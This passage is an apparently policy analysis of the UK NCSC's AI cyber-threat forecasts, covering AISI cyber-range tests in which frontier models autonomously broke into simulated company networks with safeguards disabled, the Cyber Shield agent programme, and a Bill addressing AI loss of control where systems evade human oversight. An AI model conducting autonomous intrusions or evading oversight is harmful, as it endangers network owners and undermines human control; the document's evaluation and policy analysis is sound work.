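Tests in 2026 gave more reason to doubt the forecast. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and measures how far a model can get into them. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitated a small, weakly defended network. The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic* quotes Ciaran Martin comparing Mythos to a football striker who is brilliant against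 teams without a goalkeeper.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, whose design the NCSC reviewed. The range represents the network of a fictional firm that produces sensitive commercial research, and it has stronger security controls and no planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

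GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so members of the public could not simply repeat the attack. A misconfiguration gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. The range had no cloud systems, real users or security team, so AISI could not tell whether the models would have avoided detection or kept their access in a live network.

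In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most used basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials.

The analysts made the 2025 forecast because they expected that skilled people would have to stay involved. That reason no longer holds for breaking into a fairly well-secured network that nobody is monitoring. The forecast has not strictly failed, since things rated "unlikely" do happen and an "advanced" attack normally has to get past people who are watching for it. The NCSC also did not define "advanced" or specify whether "to 2027" includes that year.

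### The December 2026 post

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on the day AISI published them, in a post by Peter Haigh titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes the post in detail. The NCSC warned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet basic government security standards, but that defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks.

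"Possible – perhaps likely" is not a phrase from the yardstick, so readers should not convert it into a percentage. The NCSC can react in a blog post within hours, while a formal assessment takes much longer, but the blog post's wording is looser. The post is also a response to AISI's findings, so it does not independently confirm them.

It contained one forecast that outsiders will be able to check. AISI's work suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by four to six months, so the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. Safeguards would then offer much less protection, since users can remove them from a model that runs on their own machines.

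Blog posts by NCSC officials can also differ in emphasis from its formal publications. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". An attacker's program gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's program may get no such signal, and its mistakes can shut down the business it is protecting. Six weeks later the NCSC's Annual Review said that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they control their own systems and can change them. It added that defenders would need investment and discipline to realise this advantage. Many may not manage this soon, for the reasons Chismon gave.

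### The 2028 forecast for critical infrastructure

In its 2026 annual review, the NCSC says it is "highly likely" that by 2028 at least one ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure will involve AI-powered malware. This is the review's most widely reported judgement. Constantin also reports that the NCSC thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by then, and that China already intends to use it against critical infrastructure.

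Press coverage has reported the probability imprecisely. The headline of AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) presented the forecast as a certainty, while the article's first sentence reduced it to "will likely". On the yardstick, "likely" can mean as little as 55%, and "highly likely" means at least 80%.

The event itself is harder to define, because "AI-powered malware" has no settled meaning. It could be ordinary ransomware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help or, much more seriously, a program that queries an AI model while it runs and changes its behaviour accordingly. Under the first definition, the forecast may already have come true without anyone noticing, since the NCSC found in 2024 that ransomware criminals were using AI for coding. Investigators may also be unable to tell from a piece of code whether AI wrote it.

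The forecast also includes no estimate of the damage to expect. An attack on a single hospital would fulfil it even if staff contained the attack within an hour. The NCSC could make the forecast testable by publishing its criteria for AI-powered malware and saying who would decide whether they had been met.

In its annual review, the NCSC also thought attackers more likely to use AI to scale up existing methods than to find entirely new flaws. AI models can find new flaws, however. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model discovered and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports that Google disrupted the first campaign to use an exploit for a previously unknown flaw that was developed with AI. Both findings are consistent with the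 NCSC's judgement, because most attackers don't need new flaws while so many old ones remain unfixed. The judgement is about what attackers are likely to do rather than the limits of AI.

### Was the NCSC too cautious?

The strongest argument for the NCSC's caution is that attackers have mostly behaved as it expected. They have used AI to improve familiar methods, and most successful attacks still begin with known flaws, stolen credentials or deception. Early claims about new models can also mislead. In April 2026 the security technologist Bruce Schneier, among others, cautioned that claims about Mythos risked overstating the immediate threat, and noted that earlier AI tools had prompted similar warnings. Companies would soon ignore the NCSC if it announced a revolution with each new model.

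The NCSC's record is weaker on what AI models can do. AISI has estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can reliably complete on their own doubles about every five months. At that rate, task length would have grown about twelvefold in the eighteen months between the second and third assessments. The NCSC had warned in 2025 that "technical surprise is likely", but its formal judgement on automated attacks did not change for most of that period. In December 2026 it told organisations that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was likely to be out of date, which must include its own first two assessments.

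In between, the NCSC issued guidance on advanced AI models in April 2026. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance to which GCHQ belongs, warned of a transformation in cyber operations: "The timeline is not years, it is months". Others also misjudged the pace. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

The criticism still has merit, because organisations plan their spending around the formal assessments and may not see each blog post. Two-year forecasts suit questions about what states want, because that changes slowly. The NCSC would serve its readers better on what AI can do by publishing a short update every few months that identified which probabilities had changed and why.

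## How the assessments feed into UK cyber policy and operations

An NCSC assessment can influence the government privately, when officials brief ministers, or publicly, through warnings, guidance, law and spending. Its influence is easiest to trace in warnings and guidance, and harder to trace in laws and budgets. No public document links an NCSC assessment of AI to an NCF operation.

### The May 2025 launch

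Pat McFadden, then the senior minister in the Cabinet Office, launched the second AI assessment at the NCSC's CYBERUK conference in May 2025. "Today we are declassifying an intelligence assessment," he said, as Tech Monitor reported. He said AI would make attacks more frequent and more intense.

McFadden's wording implies that a secret version came first and that some ministers could have read it. Outsiders do not know whether or when they read it, what they decided as a result or how much the analysts removed before publication. The NCSC's announcement, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide' created by AI threats*, calls the document only a "new report".

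The announcement warned that attackers would exploit newly disclosed flaws faster, and told organisations to use the Cyber Assessment Framework, a set of security outcomes for essential services, and 10 Steps to Cyber Security, a more general guide. Both already existed, so the assessment gave organisations another reason to follow them. The announcement also promoted a code of practice for securing AI systems, which is due to become the basis of a global standard. The government had published the code earlier that year, so it was not a response to the published assessment.

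For later measures the evidence of a link varies.

| Measure | Date | Evidence of a link to an NCSC assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to organisations | May 2025 onwards | Direct: the NCSC gives its forecasts and its advice together |
| Five Eyes call | June 2026 | Timing, and the NCSC's part in both |
| Cyber Shield | July 2026 | Officials cite the threat from AI |
| AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | October 2026 | Timing, and similar wording in a minister's statement |
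| Demand to end "tech on the cheap" | November 2026 | Direct: the NCSC pairs it with a forecast |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Due December 2026 | Unknown until publication |
| NCF operations | Secret | None in public |

### Warnings and advice

Richard Horne also moved from forecast to advice in a lecture hosted by RUSI in June 2026, where he cited the NCSC's judgement about attacks on old technology by 2028. The NCSC has published guidance on advanced AI to accompany such warnings, and some of its advice covers using AI as well as defending against it. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on how defenders can use AI to harden their systems and detect threats.

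Also in June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint call for action on advanced AI. The call had at least one traceable effect in Britain, where the NCSC cited the agencies' warning about the pace and scale of threats when it added a chapter on AI to its research problem book in October. Because the agencies share intelligence, their agreement is weaker evidence for the warning than five independent findings would be.

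By November the NCSC was blunter. In *Cyber chief*, its announcement about AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure, it blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and called for urgent investment. The argument depends on its forecasts. Neglected equipment was less of a risk when few attackers had the skill or time to find its weaknesses, but AI reduces the skill and time they need. The NCSC can only advise, and most of the organisations it was addressing are free to ignore it.

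### Cyber Shield

The government also plans to use AI for defence on a national scale. Security minister Dan Jarvis outlined a national "cyber shield" in April 2026, and the Cabinet Office then asked AI companies for help, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. GCHQ director Anne Keast-Butler announced in May that her agency had drawn up a blueprint, and the NCSC published details on 7 July.

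Cyber Shield would consist of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses as an attacker does, and "blue" agents would defend against them. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, the agents would first find vulnerabilities and threats, then fix problems automatically, and eventually share what they learned and contain breaches. The plan also includes scanning the internet addresses of critical British systems for exposed flaws and blocking known malicious sites nationwide.

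The NCSC is developing the system with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and wants AI companies, infrastructure operators and universities to join. It will start with government and critical sectors before moving to products that companies can sell more widely. Accounts differ on who would control the agents. ITPro describes national operations under the authority of individual organisations, while Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* reports that agents could also act on behalf of the UK. This matters to a hospital, for example, because an agent that shuts down the wrong server could interrupt treatment.

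Muncaster (2026) reports in *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense* that the NCSC explained the urgency of the national programme by saying attackers would soon be capable of "fully autonomous attacks operating across the complete intrusion lifecycle". The NCSC's formal assessment at the time still rated fully automated advanced attacks as unlikely up to 2027. The two statements are compatible if "soon" meant after 2027 or if the attacks were not advanced. Even so, the forecast the NCSC used to promote the programme was more alarming than its published assessment.

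Security practitioners welcomed the idea but doubted that it would work as planned. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old systems and slow patching would stop organisations from defending themselves at machine speed. Michael Jepson, who tests companies' defences at CybaVerse, said that he often finds weak passwords and badly configured systems, and that many breaches come from process failures that an AI agent would not flag. The NCSC also acknowledges "significant delivery challenges".

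The evidence is better for a narrower use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister's statement to Parliament, reports that two pilots found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. Repairing code is easier than defending a live network against an intruder, so the pilots are evidence for only the first stages of Cyber Shield. The government's case study of this work, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, justifies the work by citing the AI Security Institute's tests of new models. This suggests that the tests influenced the decision at least as much as the NCSC's forecasts did.

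The October 2026 budget gave Cyber Shield £60 million for its first phase. In its 2026 annual review, the NCSC still describes Cyber Shield as a programme "to build" the capability (NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026)).

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the 2018 regulations that set security duties for essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. It would extend them to data centres, critical suppliers and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Regulated organisations would have to give a first notification within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both the regulator and the NCSC would receive these notifications.

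Officials had completed the Bill's main provisions by 2022, according to *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC published its first AI assessment two years later, so AI forecasts did not inspire those provisions. The Bill may, however, improve future assessments. Organisations would have to report significant breaches even when services kept running, which would give the NCSC better evidence of state hackers who break in and wait.

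The provisions on AI came late. In September 2026 ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the Bill against AI-enabled attacks and loss of control, in which AI systems evade human oversight. One possibility was to have organisations report near misses.

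A week later the government tabled an amendment that would help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow. Smith's opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) argues that a new clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Much will depend on the secondary legislation, because investigating an incident properly may require access to a foreign company's model.

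Narayan's statement cites no NCSC assessment, but it warns that AI is increasing "the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks". The NCSC named the same three effects in its main judgement, published a month later. The minister may have seen a draft, or the phrase may already have been common in government. Unlike the minister, the NCSC qualified its claim with "highly likely".

The Bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords will consider it again on 7 December. Martin reports that enforcement is not expected before 2028. The NCSC thinks that by that year attackers will likely be using AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure. Narayan does not mention the NCF, and there is little reason to give it a role in a law about the duties of those who run networks.

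### The National Cyber Action Plan

The National Cyber Action Plan is more likely to cover both attack and defence. It began as a national cyber strategy due by the end of 2025. The government renamed it, postponed it in July 2026 when Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister, and then missed a mid-November date. Martin's sources expect it on 9 December. The NCF's commander, Neal-Hopes, wrote that "we eagerly await" the plan in his foreword to the collection MacColl and colleagues published earlier in the year.

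Its contents are still secret. Narayan has promised that it will set out an approach to cyber security "for the age of AI", and Martin understands that its three pillars will be threat, growth and resilience. People familiar with the plan expect it to reflect a division that Horne made in his June lecture:

- The near space is the defence of individual organisations.
- The mid space is the cloud, technology and telecommunications infrastructure that they share, most of it privately owned.
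- The far space is offensive action against adversaries.

If the plan follows this scheme, it will have to include something on the far space, but it may not include much on the NCF. Martin's sources think the important details will be in its implementation timetable.

### Whether warnings lead to investment

The main objection to this approach is that years of warnings and voluntary advice have not persuaded organisations to spend enough. The NCSC's own statements support this objection. It recommended the Cyber Assessment Framework in May 2025, and in July 2026 it said that many organisations were still falling short of the framework's aims. RUSI's *UK cyber agency pushes for 'strategic policy agenda' as government efforts stall* (2025) quotes a researcher who thought the NCSC was growing frustrated with companies that could make more secure technology "but aren't".

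In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee also criticised the government, warning that ministers appeared "complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including cyber attacks from Russia, China and Iran. Baroness Northover, a member of the committee, told Martin that the continued absence of the Action Plan was "not just frustrating, it is serious".

Officials reply that a substantial amount of work is under way despite the delays. Besides the money for Cyber Shield, the October budget set aside £70 million for an NCSC centre that will use AI to search for vulnerabilities, £120 million over four years for the AI Security Institute and £40 million for a unit to deal with threats from AI agents. A National Security Bill expected next year would reform the law on computer misuse and enact the ransomware proposals. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan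 said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

Cyber Shield's first phase and the vulnerability centre together cost £130 million, which is small beside the possible losses. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, estimates that an attack on critical national infrastructure could temporarily raise borrowing by more than £30 billion, according to SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025). Cutting the chance of such an attack by one percentage point would therefore avoid about £300 million of expected borrowing. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how much either measure would reduce the risk, but the spending could be worthwhile even if the NCSC's probabilities are somewhat too high.

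However, public money does not solve private underinvestment. The Bill covers essential services and their suppliers, so much of the economy still depends on advice and a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge. The government describes the pledge as a central pillar of the Action Plan, but the companies most willing to sign are probably those that already take security seriously. A planned consultation on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit" could lead to greater change. A software company can often leave its customers to pay for its mistakes, and liability would give it a financial reason to prevent them.

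### What changes for the National Cyber Force

The assessments may well affect the NCF, because the ministers who set its priorities can read them. If the ministers gave ransomware groups higher priority after reading about AI in the assessments, the public would probably not find out.

The government published the Strategic Defence Review in June 2025, a month after McFadden's launch, but only the timing connects the two. The review recognised the growing importance of cyber and electronic warfare and proposed the new military command for them. Swinney argues in the RUSI collection that the main difficulty is cultural rather than technical, and that reorganisation will bring little military advantage unless the armed forces also develop a "warfighting culture" for cyber operations.

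The NCF official "DW" values the force's three principles but doubts that they will suit the 2030s as they stand. DW imagines three versions of 2035: one in which people are more closely integrated with computers, one in which cities rely on AI, and one in which corporations lead the governance of technology. DW suggests that such changes should lead Britain to reconsider its commitment to some of the principles. For example, if a single AI system ran a city's traffic lights, power supply and ambulances, planners would struggle to disrupt one service without affecting the others.

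Stefan Soesanto and Wiktoria Gajos, also writing in MacColl and colleagues, raise a similar concern about war. They describe six types of military cyber campaign, from attacking military assets to degrading civilian infrastructure, and argue that success depends on building up access and disruption over time. They suggest that a commitment to responsibility may limit Britain's ability to run such campaigns.

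Van der Walt and his co-authors think restraint can be a strength. They point out that Russia and China also work under constraints, though theirs are designed to preserve deniability and keep up political pressure. They think the British principles cause trouble when planners apply them only to the technical side of an operation, but could become "force multipliers" if applied to the wider contest over what people believe and combined with democratic strengths such as transparency.

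The two sides are fairly close, since DW wants to adapt the principles and van der Walt's group wants to apply them differently. AI makes the choice more urgent. An AI agent inside an adversary's network could take its next step before officials could review the last one, which would make it hard to keep reassessing the risk of escalation. But an agent that spread to a hospital by mistake would cause the harm that the principles are meant to prevent. The NCF could deal with much of this by deciding in advance which systems an agent may access and when it must stop. The force would then keep its principles but change how it meets them, and the NCSC's forecasts, which extend only to 2028, give it no reason to go further.
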